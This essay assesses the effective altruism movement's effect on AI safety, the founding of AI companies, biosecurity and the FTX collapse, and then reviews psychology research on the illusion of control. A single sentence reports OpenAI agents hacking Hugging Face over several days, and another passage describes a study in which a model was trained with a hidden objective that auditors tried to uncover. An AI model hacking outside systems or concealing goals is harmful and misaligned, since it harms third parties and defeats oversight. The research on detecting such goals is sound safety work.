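Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people might be unable to control an AI far more capable than themselves, and that such an AI might not share their aims. Elon Musk recommended the book and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also recommended it, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised it on his blog. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on making AI beneficial. Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, a leading figure in machine learning, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars.

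The field has grown much larger since then. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by the news site Transformer, reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of both Transformer and the field. The increase measures activity rather than results, and ChatGPT would have drawn many students to the subject anyway.

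METR, a charity that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a better claim to an intermediate result. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and its staff tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. That year they also urged companies to commit in advance to stronger safeguards once their models reach certain levels of ability. Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. A small group thus changed what the largest companies promise, but the promises were voluntary, and a company can rewrite its policy when keeping it becomes expensive.

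Some technical work has also produced results that outsiders can check. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. Among other methods, the successful teams used interpretability tools, which translate a network's internal activity into something people can understand. The researchers had planted the objective themselves, so the result doesn't show that anyone could find one that arose by accident in a more capable model.

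Governments now do some of this testing. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the United States soon followed, and Christiano became head of safety at the American institute. In California, a charity with funding from Open Philanthropy co-sponsored a bill on catastrophic AI risks, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A year later he signed a weaker law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

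In biosecurity, *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) credits the movement with funding tests of sewage for new diseases and helping to bring germ-killing ultraviolet lamps to market. Both could reduce the harm from ordinary epidemics as well as engineered ones, so the case for them doesn't depend on any view of the far future. Neither has yet proved effective in a pandemic.

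Mirror bacteria are a clearer example of a change of course. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules of life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause a global disaster and that nobody should make them. Open Philanthropy had supported the investigation that led to the warning. Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells and gave it up. Mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and other biologists might have raised the alarm in time. But the field was small and hardly anyone had studied the danger. Few of the movement's other projects link a grant so directly to a decision not to build something dangerous.

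### Would it have happened anyway?

When Matthews announced his change of mind in 2026, a sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that being right about the pace of AI is different from having made it safer. The sceptic couldn't name a breakthrough by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 25 years or by Redwood in five. The sceptic also argued that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had spread the fear of intelligent machines decades earlier, and that companies would have studied interpretability anyway because customers don't want a product nobody understands. Australia was considering a safety institute, and a local group with roots in the movement had campaigned for one, but the government mostly talked about fake pornography and jobs.

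Defenders answered that the movement had supplied safety institutes, evaluators and training programmes with people willing to take badly paid or unglamorous jobs. They thought it was better to do this work earlier, even if others would have done it later. They also pointed to progress in interpretability. Another participant noted that this largely missed the sceptic's point, because listing new organisations does not show that they reduce the risk or that nobody else would have created them.

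The sceptic is probably right that governments would have set up some AI agency after ChatGPT. It is less likely that they would have focused so early on loss of control and biological weapons, or found so many people who already knew how to test for them. The argument from films is weaker, because films made the idea familiar for decades without producing a research field, whereas Musk and Altman acted within about a year of praising Bostrom's book.

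The influence of effective altruists can depend heavily on a few people, as it did in interpretability, the study of neural networks' inner mechanisms. At a 2015 conference Matthews met Chris Olah, a Google researcher who went on to do more than almost anyone to establish the field. Companies had a commercial reason to want this knowledge, but for years most spent little on it, so Olah probably advanced the field by some years. As in other young fields, his contribution is weak evidence of how much a later recruit or donor adds.

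The case that AI safety work as a whole has had a real effect is good for intermediate results. Any effect beyond those depends on whether companies and governments act on the test results. Coefficient Giving mentions that Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, over several days. An independent investigation can help developers prevent a repeat, but this one took place because existing safeguards had failed.

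### How people who feared AI helped to build it

Some of the movement's critics think it has had far more influence through the AI companies it helped than through safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now build the strongest public AI models, and people worried about AI helped start all three.

DeepMind came first, in London in 2010. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) traces part of its origin to Yudkowsky, who at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI and only later came to fear it. He inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. According to Business Insider, Thiel put in about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant investment. Demis Hassabis, another founder, had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, which suggests he had few other investors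 to turn to.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given heavily to AI safety, also invested, though his role is easy to exaggerate. In a reply to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk did not trust Google with a technology as powerful as AI, and in December 2015 he, Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that was supposed to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had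 been attacking Altman's work, so Altman may have enjoyed exaggerating, but Hagey's account supports much of what he wrote.

Most of these people were not effective altruists. Thiel and Musk had their own reasons for investing in AI, and Yudkowsky was writing about AI before the movement existed. The movement's role becomes clearer in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI.

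### The $30 million grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, not from the money itself. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another member. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was likely to have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on safety. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

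Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement in response.

Critics objected at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI mainly gained the approval of a respected funder. For comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* lists its October 2017 grant to Yudkowsky's institute as $3.75 million, also over three years.

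In the Forum discussion *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*, a respondent who had looked through the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. OpenAI was already more than a year old. The respondent thought that without the grant it would probably have run short of money sooner, and so created its for-profit company and raised its next round before 2019.

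Someone else compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. If OpenAI could have spent $100 million without the grant, the grant's 30 extra draws would raise its chance of at least one success from 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) to 73% (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). If it could have spent $1 billion, success was almost certain anyway and the grant added about 0.001 percentage points. The lower figure is more realistic, because OpenAI later said it had received only about $135 million in donations as a non-profit, although its founders had announced pledges of $1 billion. The respondent objected that investors will pay for smaller successes along the way and don't wait for one great one.

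On this evidence, the grant didn't create OpenAI, but it could have helped OpenAI reach its breakthroughs. It also bought a board seat, though the effect of that seat is unclear. The respondent said that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda, but that it is hard to prove what difference any board member made. Karnofsky later rated the grant as neither among the funder's better grants nor among its worse ones.

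### Anthropic and the race

The movement played a much larger part in Anthropic. Seven OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found it in 2021. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with the technology, though personal conflicts also played a role. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists. Tallinn led the first investment round of $124 million, according to Huxiu's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026), a hostile Chinese account of the company's origins. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses invested about $500 million. Without the movement and its close allies, Anthropic would probably not exist, or would be a very different company.

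Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Its shares began trading in November 2026, and its market value closed the first day at about $1.76 trillion but later slipped closer to $1 trillion. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by proving that careful development can succeed commercially, so that other companies have to compete on safety too. Karnofsky has defended OpenAI on similar grounds. He agrees that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thinks another company in OpenAI's place would probably have cared less about the dangers.

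Critics reply that each company founded to make AI safe has given its rivals another reason to hurry. Musk helped found OpenAI because he distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted it. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a small language model before a competitor did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the email from the 2026 court case between Musk and Altman. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google rushed to catch up.

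Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against using AI to build more powerful AI. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the company over safety two months earlier.

Safety research may also have sped up AI more directly. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, who wanted AI systems to follow human wishes, showed how to train them using people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Christiano has defended the research, arguing that simpler methods would have produced similar products at about the same time.

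AI would very likely have advanced without OpenAI, but the race to build powerful AI could plausibly have started a year or more later. Google already had the researchers, computers and money, and in 2017 its staff invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Transformer* points out that a university could have afforded to train the first GPT model in 2018.

Bringing AI forward by a year could matter a great deal. Suppose each extra year of preparation would have lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. If people worried about AI brought it forward by one year, but their safety work lowered the risk by 3 points, they have reduced the risk by 2 points overall. If they brought AI forward by three years and their safety work lowered the risk by only 1 point, they have increased the risk by 2 points. Nobody knows any of these numbers well enough to rule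 out either case.

The best-supported claim about the movement's influence on AI is that it helped decide who builds the technology. Whether this has made a catastrophe less likely remains open. The example of Anthropic suggests that a small group can affect the future but can't choose its direction.

### The board that could not dismiss its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. On paper, this was the kind of control a non-profit board was meant to have. Of the four members who voted to remove him, Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and Tasha McCauley was on the board of a leading effective altruist charity. The other two were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

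Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Sutskever changed his mind and signed the letter too. Altman returned after five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

There is little evidence that effective altruists on OpenAI's board fired Altman to stop a dangerous technology, though people often describe the firing that way. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, for instance by not telling it in advance about the release of ChatGPT. The interim chief executive said that the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety, and a law firm's review reached a similar conclusion. Altman had also been trying to push Toner off the board.

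Whatever the motives were, the failure shows the limits of the board's power. The board could legally dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without the support of its staff and investor, and it didn't explain itself well enough to win them over. By the following summer Sutskever had left, and so had Jan Leike, with whom he had led OpenAI's main team on controlling superhuman AI. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The people who had hoped to steer OpenAI from its board had less say in it than before, much as Szilard had less say over the bomb after the army took over the project.

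A board with no ties to effective altruism might have removed Altman for the same reasons and lost in the same way, or it might never have tried. The episode is therefore poor evidence about effective altruists' competence, and better evidence that a formal position can give someone much less control than it appears to.

### FTX

Bankman-Fried is the most dramatic case of one member's influence. Over lunch in 2012, MacAskill encouraged him to "earn to give", or take a well-paid job in order to donate. Bankman-Fried worked at a trading firm, then founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. By early 2022 he was worth over $20 billion on paper.

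In February 2022 Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, for work on subjects including AI safety and pandemics. MacAskill was one of its advisers.

In November 2022 customers tried to withdraw their money and FTX couldn't pay. Alameda had been using their deposits, and about $8 billion was missing. The fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grantees lost money they had been promised, and some worried they would have to repay what they had already spent. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

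Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, attributes the fraud to the movement's ethics, arguing that earning to give means overlooking what a job does as long as the donations are large enough. Torres also accuses MacAskill and others of spreading the story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when he was actually using private jets and a $35 million penthouse.

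The first charge is too simple. MacAskill and other leaders had publicly opposed committing fraud for the sake of charity, and most people who earn to give commit no crime. But the movement did shape Bankman-Fried's career, supply many of his first colleagues and give him credibility. In 2018 several of those colleagues left Alameda because of how he ran it, and some warned leaders of the movement about him. Even without predicting a fraud, the leaders could have seen that relying on one man in an unregulated business was risky.

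MacAskill's lunch with Bankman-Fried is an unusually clear case of large counterfactual impact, since Bankman-Fried had been considering a job with an animal charity. It is also an equally clear failure of foresight, because people who had spent years estimating risks to humanity missed a serious risk to their own fund. This is a reason to trust their judgement less about friends and donors, though it doesn't prove them wrong about pandemics or AI.

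Stolen FTX deposits had helped fund Anthropic, a leading AI company. FTX's administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the money to help repay customers.

### Money and closeness to industry in 2026

The criticism intensified as Anthropic prepared to sell its shares. Shultz (2026) objects in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the sale has made billionaires and multimillionaires of many people in or near the movement. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Earlier in 2026, before the company's value rose further, a participant in the Forum exchange valued these pledges at about $38 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given.

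Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a different complaint, that most of the movement's money goes back into the movement. Its author, Jacob Davis, finds that nearly $490 million of about $840 million in Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risks, and only about $150 million to global health. In his view, the conferences, fellowships and think tanks mainly support a small community linked to the technology industry. He also doubts that AI safety meets the movement's own criteria, because no one has a reliable plan for making advanced AI safe, and he thinks a field that includes a company worth over $1 trillion can hardly be called neglected.

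The last point confuses two kinds of spending. Investors value Anthropic for the products it can sell, so a high share price doesn't mean that anyone is paying for safety. It also isn't suspicious in itself that AI safety money goes to AI safety researchers, since cancer charities fund cancer researchers. It matters more whether people outside the field check the work, and here Transformer supports Davis's complaint. It describes a field whose funders, researchers and company employees often live, work and socialise together, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Researchers often publish on their own websites, and some have rediscovered methods that other computer scientists already knew.

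Torres's examples of luxury matter less for the risk of catastrophe, but they bear on motives. An organisation MacAskill co-founded bought a country house in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million to host events, and Torres says MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote a book. Defenders argued that one major donor recruited at such an event could cover the cost, and some people had in mind another donor like Bankman-Fried. This is possible in principle, but the same argument would justify almost any expense.

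*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that humanists should take the lead on AI because effective altruists are too entangled with its makers and too willing to let it inherit the future. The ties are close. Karnofsky, whose wife is Daniela Amodei, now works at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving from researching AI risk at Open Philanthropy to designing the character of Anthropic's AI model. Such moves put people who worry about AI where the decisions are made, but leave fewer people free to criticise those decisions.

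The money creates a conflict even for a sincere donor. Suppose she has promised $1 billion in Anthropic shares to charity, and a pause in AI development would halve their price. The pause would cost her causes $500 million. She may be right to support it anyway, but she has a strong reason to hope it isn't necessary. Critics have not shown that this conflict has changed any particular grant, and it would be hard to show, because funders don't have to disclose which proposals they chose not to seek.

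Olvera answers that people are judging the movement by its loudest minority. Most people Olvera knows in AI safety work on concrete problems such as cybersecurity, computer chips and export controls, and don't think that AI will probably kill everyone. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with roots in the movement, estimates that its donors have saved about 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children. That estimate is a good answer to someone who thinks the movement only funds itself. It doesn't show whether the work on catastrophes succeeds, because AI safety lacks the kind of evidence we have that bed nets save lives.

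The movement has also made powerful enemies. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and other officials called the philosophy dangerous. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before they lead to laws. She notes that public concern seems to have grown since then, and that 63% of Americans in one poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The movement may have helped make AI risk a political subject, but it cannot decide which side takes it up.

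### A change of target

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) observes that some longtermists now worry less about extinction, the danger that first drew them to this work, and more about futures in which people survive but a small group uses AI to seize extreme power. She sees some good reasons for the change. AI models understand human intentions better than many people expected ten years ago, progress has been fast but not instantaneous, and the US government has become less respectful of the separation of powers. But she also suspects that people are influenced by the mood around them, and that concentrated power is easier to discuss with outsiders than extinction.

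MacAskill replied that most AI disasters would not end humanity. He gave a less than 1% chance that something happens by 2100 to stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation. In a survey he ran at a meeting on existential security, 16 people ranked the concentration of human power first, AI that seeks power for itself second and biological risks fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he had already urged the movement to work on the whole transition to a world with advanced AI, including the welfare of AI systems and their effect on public debate.

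Changing priorities when the world changes is better than defending old ones out of pride, but it makes it harder to argue that people can control their influence. Hutchinson still doubts that people can predictably affect much besides extinction over the very long run. A law against the abuse of AI may last for ten years or shape institutions for much longer, and few people can tell in advance which. Donors who now choose between political systems, not just between survival and extinction, also need to be right about which system is better, and many more people can reasonably disagree with them about that.

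## Surveys and psychology: motives and inflated self-assessment

Hutchinson suspects that longtermists' choice of cause partly follows the mood around them. Critics who accuse them of self-importance make a more personal charge, that people believe their work prevents catastrophes because they want it to. Matthews made a version of this charge in 2015, when he suggested that computer scientists had talked one another into believing that computer science would save the world. Psychologists have studied how accurately people judge their own control and virtue, and researchers have run several surveys on what kind of person joins effective altruism. But there appears to be no study that measures grandiosity among people who work on global catastrophes, so any claim that they are unusually grandiose is a guess.

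### Choosing a lottery ticket

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described an "illusion of control", in which people expect to succeed more often than the real odds justify. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her best-known experiment. Office workers bought a $1 lottery ticket, and just before the draw Langer asked them to name a price for selling it back. The 27 people who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, while the 26 who had been given one by the experimenter asked for $1.96. In another experiment, Langer offered people the chance to swap their ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their original numbers one at a time over several days, 64% refused, compared with 32% of those who had learned them all at once.

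These people may not have thought they were more likely to win. Perhaps they liked the player on the ticket, or imagined how they would feel if they gave it up and it won. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) therefore asked about the odds more directly, in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, some people chose three numbers from one to six and others received three at random. On a nine-point scale, the choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 and the others at 5.45. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents of a 50-cent bonus on their number.

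An effect did appear in some later experiments, in which people guessed which of several boxes held a prize. A minority of those who chose a box themselves rated it as the most likely. But when Klusowski and colleagues asked for ratings both before and after the choice, they found that these people had already favoured that box before choosing it. Clark and Wohl find this convincing but don't think it refutes Langer's idea, since people who play their children's birthdays in a lottery also start with a mistaken belief about the numbers.

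The same may be true of careers. Someone who joins an AI safety organisation usually already thinks that its work will help. If she is still confident a year later, that doesn't show that the job has inflated her opinion of herself. Nor is it evidence that the work helps, because she was just as confident before she started.

### When the good outcome happens anyway

People are more likely to overestimate their control when the result they want is common. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience* gives the example of someone who presses one of two buttons to make a happy face appear on a screen. Even if the choice of button makes no difference, they will report having some control when the face appears 75% of the time, but little or none when it appears 25% of the time.

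*Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* describes an experiment in which 100 people, about half of them problem gamblers, decided whether to give a medicine to fictitious patients. The medicine did nothing, but most patients recovered anyway. The gamblers rated its effect at 71 on average and the others at 57, though the correct answer was 0. Those who gave the medicine more often tended to think it was more effective.

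People who try to prevent catastrophes are in much the same position. If the annual chance of a global catastrophe is 0.2%, they will get the result they want in 99.8% of years even if their work has no effect. If they judged their influence as the participants judged the medicine, those who worked the most would be the most convinced that their work helped. Nobody has tested this, and it would apply to diplomats and public health officials as much as to effective altruists. A long run of years without a catastrophe could make people in the movement more confident than they should be, even though few of them cite it as proof of their success.

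Early success can have a similar effect. Langer and Jane Roth found in 1975 that people who guessed the results of coin tosses thought they were better at it if their wins came near the beginning. Eben, Chen and colleagues reproduced the result online in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2022), although the effect was smaller than they expected. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, also lists a later study with mixed results. Forecasting AI involves skill, so people whose early predictions came true have better grounds for confidence than someone who guesses coin tosses, but they could still give themselves too much credit for a few lucky predictions.

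People sometimes overestimate their control and sometimes underestimate it. Collins (2016) points out in *The illusion of the illusion of control* that most experiments give participants no control at all, so the only possible mistake is to overestimate it. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore varied how often a mouse click changed the colour of a screen. People overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, and underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time.

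This finding calls for caution because Gino handled all the data, and Harvard has since found that she committed misconduct in other research, though she denies it. But Many Co-Authors' *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control* reports that Moore has repeated one of the experiments and largely confirmed its results. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, a small donor is likely to overestimate their influence, while a health minister may underestimate theirs.

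### Feeling more moral than other people

Most people think they are more moral than average. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked people online to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, on a scale from 1 to 7. For "trustworthy", they gave themselves a mean rating of 6.10 and the average person 4.30. For "deceptive", the means were 2.07 and 3.34.

Part of this gap is reasonable, because people know less about strangers than about themselves and can cautiously rate strangers near the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay estimated how large a gap this would justify and treated the rest as irrational. Nearly all of the 270 people in the main analysis inflated their moral qualities, and they inflated them more than their competence or sociability.

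In a later pair of studies, reported in *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, Tappin and McKay tested whether people who feel especially morally superior behave differently. In one study, with 827 participants, people could send up to 20 cents to a stranger. The experimenters tripled the money, and the stranger decided how much to return. In the other, with 825 participants, people divided 30 cents between themselves and a stranger who had no say. Feeling morally superior was unrelated to how much people sent, returned or shared.

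These studies don't help distinguish effective altruists from their critics. If almost everyone overrates their own morality, then both a donor and a critic who calls the donor vain probably do too. The games also involved only a few cents, and nobody knows whether the results would hold for decisions about careers or large gifts.

### Communal narcissism

Some people take a much grander view of their own goodness. In *Communal Narcissism*, Gebauer, Sedikides and colleagues (2012) asked participants to list grandiose thoughts they sometimes had about themselves. Many wrote that they were exceptionally intelligent or powerful, but about a third of the thoughts that could be classified were about being exceptionally kind or helpful. Gebauer and colleagues turned these into a questionnaire with 16 statements, each rated from 1 to 7. The statements include "I am going to bring peace and justice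 to the world" (quoted by the website Choosing Therapy) and "I am going to solve world poverty" (mentioned by the researcher Christopher Barry in an interview with PsyPost).

People with high scores wanted admiration and power as much as ordinary narcissists did, but sought them by being helpful. In a study of 106 German students, high scorers rated themselves as very warm and considerate, but their fellow students rated them as less warm and considerate than others. This suggests that people who are proud of how much they help can be wrong about it, and that those around them may notice.

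People who want to save the world may not score highly on the questionnaire. Agreeing with "I am going to solve world poverty" means predicting success, and a donor who accepts a one-in-a-billion chance of making a difference expects to fail. Researchers could test this by giving the questionnaire to AI safety researchers, nurses and engineers, and asking their colleagues to rate them too.

Observers' impressions are a poor substitute for such a study. In an experiment described in *Too Good to be Liked?*, participants read about a person who was either very helpful or not especially so, and who was either modest or a show-off. They rated the modest, very helpful person at 5.91 for communal narcissism, and the modest person who wasn't especially helpful at 4.23. So people tend to suspect that those who do a lot of good think too highly of themselves, even when they don't boast.

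Narcissists can also do good. Song, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *I'm More Prosocial than Others*, surveyed 932 people and found that the more narcissistic ones were more inclined to help in public, but not when they would remain anonymous. In two experiments with 200 and 170 people, stories designed to make participants feel more narcissistic also affected how much money they actually gave. A vain donor's money is as useful as anyone else's, but a donor who wants admiration may prefer to fund a famous institute over dull work that would reduce the risk of catastrophe more.

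### What surveys say about effective altruists

The psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues developed scales for two attitudes that they think a person needs to be drawn to effective altruism. Expansive altruism is a willingness to make sacrifices for others, including people far away. Effectiveness-focus is a preference for whatever helps most, even if another way of helping feels more natural. Vael Gates, who taught on a Stanford course called Preventing Human Extinction, summarised their results for about 250 people recruited online. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.4 for both attitudes. About 49% scored at least 4 on both, 14% at least 5, and 3% at least 6.

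This fits the idea that few people find effective altruism attractive when they first hear of it. A reader who reanalysed the data warned that the scales might predict interest in effective altruism partly because the researchers had designed them to. Neither scale measures how much influence people think they have.

*People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes a study of members of Giving What We Can, who promise at least 10% of their lifetime income to effective charities. According to the abstract, reproduced in *Other data*, the survey covered 536 people and compared members with other people from the same countries. Members cared about a wider range of beings, enjoyed thinking more and were more willing to consider evidence against their own views. They were also better at recognising fear in faces. According to an answer in *Personality traits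 associated with being involved in EA*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a 2018 survey of the movement also found that respondents strongly enjoyed thinking, but found nothing remarkable about their concern for people in distress.

These results count slightly against the charge of arrogance, because people who consider opposing evidence should be better at correcting an inflated opinion of themselves. But the members described their own open-mindedness, and people who value open-mindedness may exaggerate their own. Also, many members give to global health and don't work on catastrophes.

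Giving up a tenth of one's income is a real sacrifice, but it doesn't reveal a person's motive, since people can make sacrifices out of compassion, guilt or a wish for admiration. Surveys of wellbeing are also hard to interpret. In a discussion of *EA survey personality traits in the EA community*, participants asked whether the effective altruism movement makes its members anxious or attracts people who were already anxious. To find out, researchers would have to start following people before they joined.

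### Feeling responsible for the whole world

In *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, Elmore, who campaigns against building superintelligent AI, describes overestimating one's responsibility from personal experience. Elmore says it is easy to feel that saving the world is one's own job, and so to be angry with oneself for failing. The feeling resembles compassion, but Elmore calls it "a delusion of omnipotence". In Elmore's account, giving it up brings a moment of helplessness and grief, then relief and a calmer commitment to the work.

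Another person, who had worked on AI risk, gave a more troubling account online. People around them had urged them to take more responsibility for the outcome, and they later felt terrible about accepting responsibilities they couldn't meet. They worried that their blog posts criticising the community might lead to the world's destruction. At one point they concluded that they must have evil intentions, partly because terrible things kept happening and partly because they overestimated their control over other people.

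These accounts show that some people overestimate their influence and suffer for it, but not how many. The people who write such essays are probably those whom the feeling hurt most, or who have learned to see it as a mistake. Both accounts also describe guilt rather than vanity. A person who thinks everything depends on them may get no pleasure from the belief, so a critic can correctly say that they overestimate their influence and still be wrong to attribute this to vanity.

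### The AI messiah

In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) compares the fear of AI to religious prophecy. Briggs imagines a man who says that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. He says that if we have prepared, we will live in heaven on Earth and may spread across the galaxy, but otherwise we will all die, or worse. Briggs thinks most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have the same form, and gives them almost no weight because every earlier claim of this kind has been false.

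Readers replied that the result depends on which earlier claims one counts. A physicist who warned about atomic weapons in 1942 would also have sounded like a prophet, as would a doctor who said in January 2020 that a new disease might kill millions. An Aztec scout in 1519 could have reported the arrival of strangers with overwhelming power, and his rulers would have been wrong to dismiss him just because their priests' prophecies had failed. Briggs answered that the comparison covered only claims that promise either paradise or ruin when a godlike being arrives.

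Even the narrower comparison can only supply a prior probability, which evidence about AI can change. People can test AI systems, measure their progress and watch them fail, which they can't do with a god whose arrival is only predicted. The comparison is a stronger objection to people who rely on the opinion of others. One participant had asked members of the movement why they worried about AI, and the first reason they gave was often that many clever people did. Anyone who believes something for that reason should want to know how often similar groups of clever people have been wrong. Briggs later added that doubts about messianic claims are no reason to be complacent about AI.

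The comparison also leaves out who is thought to control the outcome, which matters for the charge of arrogance. The historian Thomas Moynihan has pointed out that in religious accounts of the end of the world, God is in control, whereas people who fear extinction believe that only humans can prevent it. A believer can prepare for the last judgement without thinking that the outcome for the world depends on them, but people who work to prevent extinction have to think that it depends on somebody. That belief can easily lead to the burden Elmore describes.

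### From motive to error

Suppose a claim such as "this project reduces the risk" has a 50% chance of being true. If a neutral judge accepts 80% of true claims of this kind and 10% of false ones, a claim she accepts has an 89% chance of being true (odds of 80 to 10). If someone who wants the claim to be true accepts 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, a claim he accepts has only a 60% chance of being true (odds of 90 to 60).

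His motive makes his opinion much weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely than it was before he spoke. A critic needs evidence about the project to conclude that it is useless. One of the replies to Briggs made this point with the example of a cheerful man who says the weather is lovely. We should allow for his cheerfulness if we are indoors, but his character is irrelevant if we are standing in the sunshine.

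Critics have motives too, because if nothing can be done about a catastrophe, nobody has to give up money or change jobs to prevent it. Suppose a critic who finds this comforting rejects 90% of false claims but also 60% of true ones. When he rejects the claim about the project, the probability that it is true falls only from 50% to 40%. Elmore thinks some people become defensive about problems they played no part in because they feel they ought to have a solution.

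Levov (2026) describes such a reaction with unusual openness in *Getting Good*, a report for The Point magazine from an effective altruism conference in New York. When Levov first heard the drowning child argument, in a talk at a college, so many objections came to mind that Levov stopped listening. Afterwards, Levov and friends attacked effective altruism from every side, and one friend held up a ripe tomato as proof that the world is a "mysterious place". Levov had just struggled through a course on a difficult work of philosophy and found the argument's simplicity insulting. Levov tried hard to forget the argument, but it kept coming back. Some of the objections may have been sound, but Levov started looking for them before considering whether the argument was right.

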